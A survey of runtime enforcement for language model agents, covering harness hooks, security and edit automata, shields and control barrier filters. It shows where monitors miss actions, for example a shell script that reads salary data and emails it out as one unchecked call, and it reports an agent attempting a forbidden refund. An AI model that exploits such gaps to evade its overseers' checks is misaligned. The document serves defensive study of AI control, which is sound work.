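# What counts as an action when enforcing constraints on language model agents

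## How a language model agent acts and where its actions are checked

A language model only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when software runs it in a loop, carrying out what the text requests and returning the results to the model. Such agents edit code, send email, pay invoices and operate other programs. The organisations that deploy them usually want some limits to hold whatever the model produces, such as a cap on payments or a ban on sending certain files outside the company. Runtime enforcement places a separate program between the agent and the systems it acts on to enforce these limits while the agent runs.

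Any rule about an agent's actions assumes a unit of action, which could be a word of output, a message, a tool call, a shell command, an operating system event, or a whole sequence of these. The choice of unit affects which violations an enforcement program can detect.

### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model the *harness*. According to *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the harness maintains the loop and the session's state, routes the model's requests to tools, mediates access to the shell, files and network, and returns results to the model.

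*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the request and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model receives the prompt as tokens (integers that stand for words or pieces of words) and generates more tokens, which software turns back into text. In Bolin's example, the output is a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. It calls the function `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user with no tool call, and a single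 request can lead to hundreds of calls.

A tool call is a small piece of data. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, it holds an identifier, the tool's name and an object containing the inputs. When the model emits one, nothing has happened in the world yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the same loop as five rules. *Infer* queries the model. *Invoke* extracts a tool call from the model's output, *Execute* runs the tool, and *Feedback* adds the tool's output to the prompt. *Terminate* ends the run when the model's output contains no call. Only Execute changes the systems that the tools act on, so a program can still stop the action between Invoke and Execute.

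### Between the proposal and the effect

After the model outputs a request for an action and before anything executes it, the action is only a *proposal*. Executing it produces its *effect*, a change in the world or a disclosure of information. An *enforcer* is a mechanism outside the model that allows, blocks or changes proposals.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can install a simple enforcer. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example script that the harness runs before any shell call containing the deletion command `rm`. If the model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation, the harness passes the call to the script. The script finds the string `rm -rf` and returns a denial, so the harness blocks the call and shows the model the reason. If an `rm` call doesn't contain that string, the script returns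 nothing, and the call continues to the harness's ordinary permission checks.

Kamath and colleagues check the call even earlier. When their enforcer, Agent-C, has access to a model's token probabilities, it tests the call during generation. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C backs up and has the model generate another.

An enforcer cannot always intervene between a model's request for a tool and the tool's execution. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and says they have usually finished by the time the customer's application receives the response. An enforcer inside that application then receives only a report of a completed action. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex itself provides, but tools from outside servers must supply their own guardrails. *Complete mediation* would prevent both problems by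 requiring every relevant action to pass through the enforcer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, allows several enforcement points to share this work, provided that together they cover every security-relevant action before execution and nothing can bypass them.

Even a proposal that the enforcer has read correctly may differ from what runs. Harnesses wrap a shell command in layers of text before launching it, and those layers can alter the command, for instance by merging two backslashes into one. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) found that 10.0% of the shell calls exposed to such alteration changed before running. Among the calls with merged backslashes, 80.7% ran the wrong action without any reported error. An enforcer that checked these commands before they were wrapped would have approved a different command from the one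 that ran.

Developers can also train or instruct a model to stay within its limits, but neither method replaces an enforcer. Both change how often the model proposes a forbidden action, and the rate seldom falls to zero. Kamath and colleagues gave agents written rules for simulated retail and airline customer service and measured how often they conformed. With no enforcer, GPT-5 reached 83.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 77.4%. In one case Sonnet 4.5 tried to refund a credit-card purchase to the customer's PayPal account, although its instructions forbade this. With Agent-C in place, both models conformed fully. These are 2025 models and later ones may well comply more often, but a higher rate would still not guarantee compliance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends treating the model as an operating system treats a program it runs, so that the system can withstand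 the model's bad behaviour. Training is still useful because an enforcer covers only the rules that somebody has written down and, as the paper concedes, nobody yet knows how to verify that written rules capture what people intended.

The other alternative is to review a log afterwards. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) runs a rule-checking engine over existing collections of agent runs, including 36,700 from a security benchmark called AgentDojo. Such a review can show which runs broke a rule and how reliably a checker detects them, but it can't stop an email that the agent has already sent. A check may use the same logic before or after an action, but it counts as enforcement only when it runs before. Timing can matter for ordinary mistakes too. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) runs small checks on tool arguments and database contents before execution, because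 a wrong write can silently corrupt the database and make the task impossible to recover.

### An office assistant with three rules

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) builds a theory of such checks around an assistant that sends email and makes payments. With two more tools, that assistant can illustrate most of the difficulties. Its tools are `read_file(path)`, `send_email(to, body)`, `transfer(to, amount)` and `run_shell(command)`, which passes any command line to the computer's shell. The company sets three rules.

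- R1: after reading the confidential folder, send nothing outside the company.
- R2: transfer at most 500 to any one recipient in a day.
- R3: never email personal data to an outsider.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), a founding paper of the field, describes a rule like R1 as a machine with two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the machine from the first state to the second, where it accepts no send operation. An enforcer for R1 therefore needs to remember only whether such a read has happened. But R1 also blocks harmless messages, so an assistant that has opened one confidential file can no longer email a caterer about lunch. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files for agents in 64 popular software repositories and found similar rules, including one that data read from `.env` (a file that typically stores passwords and keys) must not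 reach the network. In 81% of the repositories, at least one rule depended, like R1, on the order of several events or on where data had come from.

Checking R2 requires a running total for each recipient and each day. If the assistant has paid Ana 300 in the morning, a proposal to pay her 250 more that afternoon would break the rule, but a proposal to pay Ben 250 would not. For R3, no fixed test settles whether a paragraph contains personal data. As Ray points out, only a *judge* can decide that. A judge is a fallible classifier, often itself a language model.

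### Policy, trace, soundness and transparency

A *trace* is the ordered record of actions in one run. For example, a trace might be `read_file("menu.txt")` followed by `send_email("ana", "Lunch is at noon")`. Systems differ in what they record in each entry. Kamath and colleagues store the tool, its inputs, its output and relevant facts about the tools' state just before the call. Ray's enforcer bases its decisions on the actions that have taken effect, so a blocked proposal leaves no entry.

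A *policy* is a rule saying which traces are permitted. For example, R2 permits every trace in which no recipient's daily total exceeds 500. Schneider's definition also includes rules about whole sets of possible runs, but an enforcer observes one run at a time, so it can apply only rules that a single trace can satisfy or break. R1 to R3 are all of this kind. They are also safety properties, so any violation shows at a definite point in the trace and nothing afterwards can repair it.

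*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) sets out the two standards by which the field judges an enforcer. *Soundness* means that every trace the enforcer lets through complies with the policy. For example, if the policy limits Ana to 500 a day, she never receives more, whatever the model proposes. *Transparency* means that the enforcer leaves compliant traces unchanged. If the day's only payment is 200 to Ana, it goes through as proposed. The paper also allows an enforcer to replace a compliant trace with an equivalent one. Ray's stricter version requires the actions carried out to match the actions proposed at every step of a compliant trace.

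Each guarantee is trivial to meet alone. An enforcer that blocks everything is sound for R1 to R3, and one that allows everything is transparent. Meeting both is hard, and widely used products often don't. In 2026 Anthropic made a classifier that reviews each tool call the default on several Claude Code plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the margin is wide enough to suggest that the classifier catches dangerous commands much more reliably than a tired human does. The classifier is still unsound, since it would have let 116 dangerous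 commands through.

### One call, and an uncertain number of actions

Suppose the user asks for the weekly report, and the assistant makes a single call, `run_shell("python weekly_report.py")`. The script, which has been on the disk for months, opens a salary file in the confidential folder, computes some totals and emails them to an accountant at another firm. It is unclear whether this counts as one action, two or hundreds.

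Counted in tool calls, the script is one action. The trace contains only `run_shell`, with no `read_file` or `send_email`. R1 forbids a send that follows a read, so the enforcer finds no violation and Schneider's machine stays in its "no file read" state throughout, even though the salary totals have reached an outsider. The company could have the enforcer refuse every `run_shell` call, which would restore soundness but also block every harmless script.

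If we count actions by what the script does, there are two, a read and a send, and the send breaks R1. But neither reached the enforcer as a proposal. The command line contains the script's name but no information about salaries or accountants.

The operating system registers far more events. Python starts, loads its library files one by one, opens the salary file, looks up a mail server, connects to it and transmits data in pieces. *AgentSight* (2025), a monitoring tool, captures events such as program starts, file openings and network connections. Constraints can also be enforced at this level, below the tool call. Reading the confidential folder is easy to detect here, but sending data outside the company is harder to recognise. If the script passes its message to the company's own mail server for forwarding, the computer makes only an internal connection, and the events don't show that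 the message is going outside the company.

The classical theory leaves open what counts as a step. Schneider allows monitored steps to be anything from memory accesses to method calls, and calls how a run is represented "irrelevant" to his characterisation of what monitors can enforce. He is right about that general result, but for R1 the verdict on the same run changes with the representation. A proof of soundness for traces of tool calls guarantees nothing about what happens inside a tool call.

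Agents with a shell routinely produce calls like this. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave agents office work in a simulated software company. When the agents had only bash, a common shell, the median call contained four commands, and 94.3% of calls combined or chained operations. Control flow such as loops appeared in 27.5%, and the text of a loop need not show how many times it will run. Removing the shell would lower performance, since agents with bash alone scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher than agents with a catalogue of 60 specialised tools. In the one coding session that *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) inventoried, the shell could by itself produce 5 of the 10 classes of effect open to the agent.

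Researchers who only count an agent's actions also have to choose a unit. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of agents reproducing social-science results, splits each bash call into sub-commands at operators such as `&&`, which chains commands, and keeps blocks of embedded text whole. This is a sensible convention for comparing agents that use different tools, but it still counts `python weekly_report.py` as one action because the read and the send are both inside the script.

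## Actions as items on a fixed list

Classical enforcement theory assumes that what counts as one action has already been decided. An engineer defines a set of symbols in advance, such as "read a file" and "send a message", and a run of the program is represented as a sequence of those symbols. The enforcer receives them one at a time and judges each one. Security researchers used this model to determine which policies an enforcer can guarantee, and machine learning researchers later adapted it to agents that learn by trial and error.

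### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and can respond only by stopping the program. This class of mechanisms includes firewalls, operating system access checks and most other enforcement mechanisms in the literature at the time. It excludes tools that analyse a program's text before it runs, because they use information about runs that the monitor never observes. It also excludes tools that rewrite the program before it starts.

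Such a monitor works under three limits. First, it observes a single run, so the policy must be a condition that each run meets or fails on its own. Second, it has no access to future steps. If the run so far breaks the policy, the monitor must reject it immediately, even if a later step would repair the violation, because the program might stop before that step. Third, if the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

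Policies that fit these limits are *safety properties*. A policy is a safety property if every run it forbids has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a permitted run. Under R1, the run up to and including a forbidden email is such a beginning, because no later action can unsend the email.

A *liveness property*, by contrast, never fails at a definite point, since some continuation could always still satisfy it. For example, if a rule says the assistant must eventually answer every customer, a reply could still come however long a customer has waited. A halting monitor can't enforce this rule, because stopping the assistant guarantees that no reply comes. Schneider makes the same point about a shop, where a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver, but can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing more.

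Schneider proved that halting monitors enforce only safety properties, and he pointed out that they can't enforce all of them. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource is a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite moment and can't be repaired. But a monitor can't enforce this rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, since a halted program takes no more steps.

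The monitor's decisions come from a *security automaton*, which consists of a set of states, one or more initial states, a set of input symbols, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and symbol. Each step the program is about to take produces a symbol. If the automaton has a transition for that symbol from its current state, the step goes ahead and the automaton follows the transition. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the program.

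Schneider leaves the choice of symbols as open as the choice of steps, and the set of symbols may be infinite, but he requires every test on a symbol to be computable and always give a yes-or-no answer. The choice of symbols also affects how much work the monitor adds. If each symbol is a complete program state, the monitor has to run at every machine instruction, because every instruction changes the state. If the symbols are file accesses, the monitor can run inside the operating system's existing handler for those requests and adds little work.

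### R1 as a two-state automaton

Suppose the office assistant can only read files and send email. Four symbols are then enough to express R1, the ban on outside email after a confidential read:

- `read_conf`: read a confidential file
- `read_other`: read any other file
- `send_in`: email a colleague
- `send_out`: email an outsider

The automaton starts in the state "no file read", where "file" means a confidential one.

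| Current state | `read_conf` | `read_other` | `send_in` | `send_out` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no file read | move to "file read" | stay | stay | stay |
| file read | stay | stay | stay | no transition, so halt |

The automaton accepts the trace `send_out`, `read_conf`, `send_in`. It stays in "no file read" for the outside email, moves to "file read" when the assistant opens the confidential file, and stays there for the internal email. If the same actions come in the order `read_conf`, `send_in`, `send_out`, the automaton moves to "file read" on the first action and stays there for the internal email. It has no transition from that state for the outside email, so the monitor halts the assistant before the email is sent. Over these four symbols, the monitor is both sound and transparent, and it needs only one bit of memory.

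R2 can be enforced the same way, but with more memory. The state becomes the table of running totals, and a transfer has a transition only if the recipient's new total stays within the daily limit. Schneider allows an automaton to have infinitely many states, although he expects real policies to need only modest storage.

Producing the right symbols is the hard part. Someone has to write code that turns `send_email("ana", body)` into `send_in` or `send_out`, and it must also handle an internal mailing list that has an outside subscriber. Schneider warns that an automaton like this one captures the informal rule only if the program cannot send a message without producing the "send" symbol. There may be many ways to send, some of them obscure, and the engineer has to find them all. Giving the assistant back its shell adds many more, including `weekly_report.py`.

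### Monitors that hold back and add actions

Ligatti and colleagues gave the monitor more ways to intervene. Their *edit automaton* can suppress an action that the program attempts and insert one that it didn't. With these two operations, it can also accept an action, by inserting a copy and suppressing the original, or halt the program, by suppressing everything from then on.

Edit automata have an advantage over halting monitors when a run can break a rule temporarily and then satisfy it again. Suppose the company requires a ledger entry right after every transfer. The run `transfer`, `log` complies, but `transfer` alone breaks the rule. If a halting monitor allows the transfer, the assistant may crash before writing the entry. If it stops the assistant at the transfer, it blocks runs that would have complied. An edit automaton can withhold the transfer while the assistant continues as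 though it had gone through, then release both actions when the assistant proposes the ledger entry, much as databases handle transactions.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any *infinite renewal property*, provided that the empty run complies and a program can decide whether any given finite run does. Under such a property, an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. Renewal properties include every safety property, some liveness properties, such as a rule that every nonempty run must eventually perform an audit, and mixtures of the two.

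Edit automata cannot enforce some useful rules. Suppose a program must eventually close each file it opens. It could open a second file before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on forever. Every file eventually gets closed, so the run complies. But once the first file is open, at least one file is always open, so an edit automaton never reaches a point where it can safely release the actions it has held back.

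This problem disappears if every run ends, as an agent's session normally does. Every property is then a renewal property, so in theory an edit automaton could enforce almost any rule that a program can check. In practice, its extra power depends on pretending that actions have happened, which Ligatti and colleagues point out doesn't work for email. A monitor can't pretend to send a message, let the program read the reply, and then decide whether to really send the message. It may also be unable to delay an action whose effect depends on when it runs, or to insert one that requires a secret key. Language model agents run into the first limit constantly, because the model usually chooses its next call after reading the result of the last one.

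Inserting actions can also cause new errors. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, 2017) analyses 25 enforcers for Android apps. If an app's current screen is about to stop and the app hasn't released the phone's media player, one of these enforcers inserts the release and then lets the screen stop. Another inserts a command to stop playback at the same moment. Each works correctly alone, but when both are active, the release may come before the command to stop playback. The media player doesn't accept that command after its release, so the app fails with an error.

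Schneider showed that several halting monitors running side by side enforce all their policies together, because ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property. A company that lets its enforcers repair actions as well as refuse them loses this guarantee, and has to check that the combination still enforces every policy.

### Actions that an enforcer can only observe

In Schneider's waiting-time example, the clock's advance is an action that no monitor can stop. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds a theory around the distinction between *controllable* actions, which the enforcer can prevent by terminating the program, and *only observable* actions, which appear in the trace but can't be prevented by the enforcer.

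They compare two rules about time, which the trace records as one `tick` symbol per unit. One rule forbids any login for at least three time units after a failure. The enforcer can't prevent ticks or failures, but it can count ticks and refuse logins until enough have passed, so the rule is enforceable. The other rule requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. This rule is violated at a tick, which the enforcer can't refuse, so the rule is unenforceable even though it is a safety property.

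The general result gives conditions that are sufficient as well as necessary, whereas Schneider's were only necessary. A policy is enforceable exactly when three things hold:

- Every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair and that doesn't end in an only observable action.
- A program can decide whether any given finite run is the beginning of a compliant one.
- The empty run complies.

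Basin and colleagues also found that software can check whether a policy is enforceable before anyone deploys the enforcer, when the policy is a finite-state automaton like the one for R1. The check may take a lot of computation for large automata. Some policies need more memory than a finite-state automaton has, such as a rule that after a failure the system must undo its earlier actions in reverse order before it continues. An automaton for this rule needs a stack to remember what to undo, and no algorithm can decide enforceability for all stack automata.

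In the office example, midnight, when R2's daily totals return to zero, is an only observable event. R2 is still enforceable, because every violation happens at a transfer, which the enforcer can refuse. A rule that the assistant must pay each invoice within three days would not be enforceable, because the violation happens when the third day ends, which the enforcer cannot prevent. R1 is enforceable as long as the enforcer can refuse outside email. It would not be if the email tool ran on a provider's server and the enforcer only received reports of messages already sent. The company could still impose a stricter rule that the assistant may never read the confidential folder, if the enforcer can refuse reads. That rule would also guarantee R1, but it would block many harmless runs.

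Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, combined this division with the powers of the edit automaton. They sort actions by whether the enforcer can block them and whether it can add them. They use "controllable" more narrowly than Basin and colleagues do, only for actions that the enforcer can both block and add.

| Kind of action | Can the enforcer block it? | Can the enforcer add it? | Example |
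|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
| Suppressible | yes | no | sending an email |
| Insertable | no | yes | a delay before a request |
| Observable | no | no | a clock tick |

In this scheme, every action in Schneider's model is suppressible and every action in Ligatti and colleagues' model is controllable. Basin and colleagues' model has both suppressible and observable actions. The scheme is more realistic than any of these three models, but an action's kind can depend on how one describes it. Khoury and Hallé list sending data over the network as controllable and sending an email as suppressible, although an email is data sent over a network.

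### Shields for learning agents

An enforcer for R1 can wait until the last moment because it can always refuse an email, but an enforcer for a car heading for a cliff has to act before the car reaches the edge. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) observe in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that traditional enforcement methods use only the trace, and change a program's behaviour only when the trace would start to violate the rule. That may be too late for a learning system in a physical environment. To act earlier, the enforcer needs a model of what the environment can do.

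In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The usual model has a set of states, a list of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A *shield* is an enforcer, computed from a model of the environment, that removes or replaces the agent's unsafe actions.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. The model can omit most details, but it must include everything that could happen that matters to the rule. Software combines the two into a game. In each round the environment picks an observation and the agent picks an action, and the agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. Solving the game gives the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe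 forever whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if the action keeps the game inside that region.

Their worked example is a 100-litre hot water tank. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out and, while the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new setting for at least three seconds. The game for this tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. From above that level, three seconds of inflow at the highest rate with no outflow would add 6 litres and take the tank past 99, the most that the model treats as safe. An enforcer that checked only the current level would allow the valve to open at 95 litres, and might then have no permitted way to prevent an overflow.

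A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, and a *post-posed* shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields enforce the rule in every environment that fits the model, and that they remove an action only if it could lead to a violation in some such environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the real environment does something the model excludes.

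In one of their experiments, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block without hitting the walls. It moved 3 pixels per step in a space of 480 by 480 pixels and chose among eight headings, which reduced a continuous range of directions to a fixed list. The shield's input recorded only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, and computing the shield took 2 seconds. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

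When chance plays a part, a rule against every possible accident may leave the agent with no moves at all. A shield can then work with probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a software library that computes a risk for every action $a$ in every state $s$:

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\cdot V(s')$$

The sum runs over the possible next states $s'$. $V(s')$ is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ if the agent makes the safest possible choices from then on. The shield removes every action whose risk exceeds a threshold the user sets. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

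Pranger and Könighofer tested this on an agent that had to cross a grid beside a lava field. On some tiles, it had a 0.1 probability of slipping sideways. Any move where one slip could land it in the lava therefore had a risk of at least 0.1, far above the thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 they tried. With either threshold, the agent rarely fell in during training and earned high rewards early. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another grid, an opponent patrolled a fixed route and could catch the agent. A shield that assumed the worst possible opponent kept the agent safe, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the patrol. TempestPy currently has to represent every state of the model explicitly, which restricts it to small environments.

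Shields can also enforce liveness. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) designed a shield that can make a trained robot keep returning to certain places, such as a charging station. It raises the probability of actions that make progress towards the goal, and an operator can change how strongly it does this during the run. The shield can also adapt when a fault makes some of the robot's actions unavailable. It needs a complete map of which states can follow which, but not the probabilities of the environment's moves.

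The office assistant's enforcer needs no model of the environment for R1 and R2, because only the assistant's own actions can break them and the enforcer can always refuse those. It would need one for a rule that the company's bank balance must never fall below zero, because suppliers may collect money by direct debit. The enforcer would have to keep enough in reserve for every debit that might arrive, so somebody would have to supply a model of those debits. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach, and a company's suppliers are far harder to model than a water tank.

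### Six assumptions about actions

The guarantees in this literature depend on six assumptions about actions. The classical authors relaxed several of them before anyone built agents from language models.

1. *Every relevant action reaches the enforcer.* Schneider states this openly, names complete mediation as one way to achieve it, and adds that the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. Ligatti and colleagues likewise assume that a program can't get around its monitor. Basin and colleagues relax the enforcer's power to prevent actions, but even the actions that it can't prevent still appear in its input.

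2. *The enforcer can determine whether an action breaks the rule.* Schneider requires computable tests, and both Ligatti and colleagues and Basin and colleagues require a procedure that always reaches a verdict. Shields with risk thresholds relax this in one respect, since they allow for uncertainty about what will happen after an action. They still assume that the model correctly marks which states are unsafe. Under R3, the uncertainty is about the action itself, because only a fallible judge can classify it.

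3. *The rule uses the same units as the enforcer's input.* Basin and colleagues make this a condition of their setting: the actions must be visible to an observer, and the policy must refer to those same actions. Shields relax the condition by adding a translation. Users of TempestPy normally write a function that maps each of the agent's observations to a state of the model, and an error in that function can undo the guarantee. For the grid environments that come with the library, software generates the model directly from the environment, so users don't need to write a translation.

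4. *The record of one trace is enough to decide.* Schneider knew that this fails for information flow, where the verdict on one run depends on what other possible runs would have revealed. The usual remedy is a stricter rule that a monitor can check on a single run. R1 is such a rule, which is why it also blocks harmless email. Shields go beyond the trace in a different way, because they also use a model of what the environment might do next.

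5. *An allowed action takes effect at once and as checked.* In a security automaton, the program performs each step as soon as the monitor accepts it. Ligatti and colleagues recognised that an action may behave differently if the monitor releases it later. Shields relax the assumption further by allowing an action to have several possible outcomes. The grid environments of Pranger and Könighofer include slippery tiles and "sticky" actions that the agent may repeat by accident. The model must still cover every outcome that could occur, and these shields read the environment's new state before each choice, so they leave out delayed observations.

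6. *Intervening is possible and harmless, and it doesn't change what the program attempts next.* Basin and colleagues dropped the first part of this assumption, and the Android enforcers of Riganelli and colleagues are a counterexample to the second. The third part hardly matters for a monitor that halts the program, since a halted program attempts nothing more. Edit automata keep it by treating the program's intended actions as a given sequence. Basin and colleagues do mention a variant in which the program receives a refusal and tries something else, but they don't study how refusals affect its later choices. Research on shields has done so. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shielded agents performed better during training. But in most of the experiments, the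 strategies they had learned produced more unsafe behaviour than those of agents trained without a shield. This happened even when the agents received a penalty for every action that the shield blocked. The results suggest that an agent trained with a shield still needs it after training ends.

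## Actions as continuous control inputs

A steering wheel or a throttle can take any value in a range, so control engineers usually represent an action as one or more numbers. They can enforce constraints on such actions with a *safety filter*, which can allow a command, block it, or change it slightly. Several research groups have tried to apply the same method to language models, whose actions are text.

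### How a safety filter works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety filter that takes the system's current state and the main controller's proposed input, and returns the input that the system receives. The returned input must keep the system safe and, as far as safety allows, stay close to the proposed one. The filter works the same way whether the controller is a human pilot, a conventional program or a neural network. This makes the method attractive for language models, because nobody has to verify the model itself.

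The filter needs a numerical definition of safety. Let $x$ be the state of the system, for example its position and speed. An engineer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is positive when the system is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. If two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, $h$ can be the distance between them minus 30.

A system can respect its limit now and still be unable to avoid breaking it later, as with the hot water tank. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. They distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state that respects the limit now, from the *safe set*, which contains only states from which the system can keep respecting it. From here on, $h(x) \ge 0$ describes a safe set, which has the same role as the winning region of a shield.

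The filter also needs a law of motion, which engineers often write as

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

Here $u$ is the input and $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which the state changes. The term $f(x)$ describes how the state would change with no input, and $g(x)$ describes how strongly the input affects it. The function $h$ is a *control barrier function* if, in every state, some input satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(x)$$

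The gradient $\nabla h(x)$ lists how fast $h$ changes with each component of the state, so the left side is the rate at which the safety margin grows or shrinks. The engineer chooses the positive constant $\alpha$. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly when $h$ is large, more slowly as $h$ falls towards zero, and not at all when $h = 0$. If the input satisfies this condition at every instant and the law of motion is reasonably smooth, a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

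The filter then picks the permitted input nearest to the proposed one:

$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{des}}\rVert^{2}\quad\text{subject to the barrier condition}$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the input that the controller proposed, $u^*$ is the input that the filter applies, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ measures the size of the difference. In any given state, the barrier condition has the simple form $a\cdot u \ge b$, where the filter can calculate $a$ and $b$ from the state. If $a$ isn't zero, the solution is a formula:

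$$u^{*}=u_{\text{des}}+\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{b-a\cdot u_{\text{des}}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}\right)a$$

If the proposal satisfies the condition, the maximum is zero and the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter moves the proposal to the nearest point on the boundary of the actions the condition permits.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter of this family on a modified F-16 fighter jet in fourteen scenarios over five flights. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and the permitted flying area, and the filter kept the aircraft within them every time. Their version needs a law of motion, a function $h$ and a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. It treats a state as safe if the backup manoeuvre would keep the aircraft within the limits from that state until it reached a condition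 that engineers already know to be safe. Near a limit, the filter mixes the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre in any proportion from 0 to 1. An enforcer for a fixed list of actions can't do this, because there is no action partway between sending an email and not sending it.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle is $x$ metres from a wall and its controller commands a speed of $u$ metres per second towards the wall. The vehicle must stay at least 2 metres away, so $h = x - 2$. For simplicity, assume that it reaches any commanded speed at once. The distance then shrinks at rate $u$, and so does $h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the barrier condition becomes $-u \ge -0.5h$, which is the rule

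$$u \le 0.5h$$

At $x = 10$ the margin $h$ is 8, and the rule permits speeds up to 4 m/s. The filter leaves a 3 m/s command from the controller unchanged, but reduces a 6 m/s command to 4 m/s, the nearest permitted speed.

The proof of safety assumes that the filter recalculates the limit at every instant. If the vehicle always drives at the limit, it slows down smoothly as it approaches, and its margin after $t$ seconds is $8e^{-0.5t}$, which never reaches zero. A real computer instead sets a speed and keeps it until the next update. The outcome then depends on how long the vehicle drives at 4 m/s:

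| Time at 4 m/s | Final position | Final $h$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6 m from the wall | 4 | safe |
| 2 seconds | 2 m from the wall | 0 | exactly at the limit |
| 3 seconds | 2 m past the wall | −4 | collision |

The filter made the same check and correction in all three cases. If each command lasts $T$ seconds, a vehicle driving at the limit reduces its margin from $h$ to $(1 - 0.5T)h$, so the rule is safe only if $T$ is at most 2. If commands last 3 seconds, the engineer needs the stricter rule $u \le h/3$, which permits about 2.7 m/s at the start.

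The duration of a command affects transparency as well as soundness. If each command lasts 1 second, the original proposal of 6 m/s would leave the vehicle a safe 4 metres from the wall, yet the filter changed it. The rule $u \le 0.5h$ is therefore stricter than necessary for one-second commands and too weak for three-second ones. A command such as "drive at 4 m/s" is an incomplete action until its duration is specified, and a guarantee about it means little before then.

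A language model that sets such commands directly would make the problem worse, because each command has to last at least until the model produces the next one. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys ways to connect language models to physical control systems and recommends keeping the model out of the fast control loop. The model acts as a supervisor that changes goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller runs at millisecond rates and a safety filter checks outputs before execution. In the example, the model could set a target of 6 m/s once and then take a minute to generate its next command, while the filter kept lowering the speed.

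Du and Chan treat the model's weaknesses as familiar faults in a control network. Response time is a delay, a failed call is a lost message that leaves the previous setting in place, and converting numbers into tokens introduces a rounding error. They model hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, as a disturbance whose size has a known probabilistic bound. This assumption is the hardest to justify, because someone would have to establish the bound for the particular model and task. Du and Chan present their stability argument as a design template rather than a theorem, and they name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Their arrangement also requires a fast physical loop to protect, which has no equivalent in an assistant that sends emails.

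### Distance, correction and motion in text

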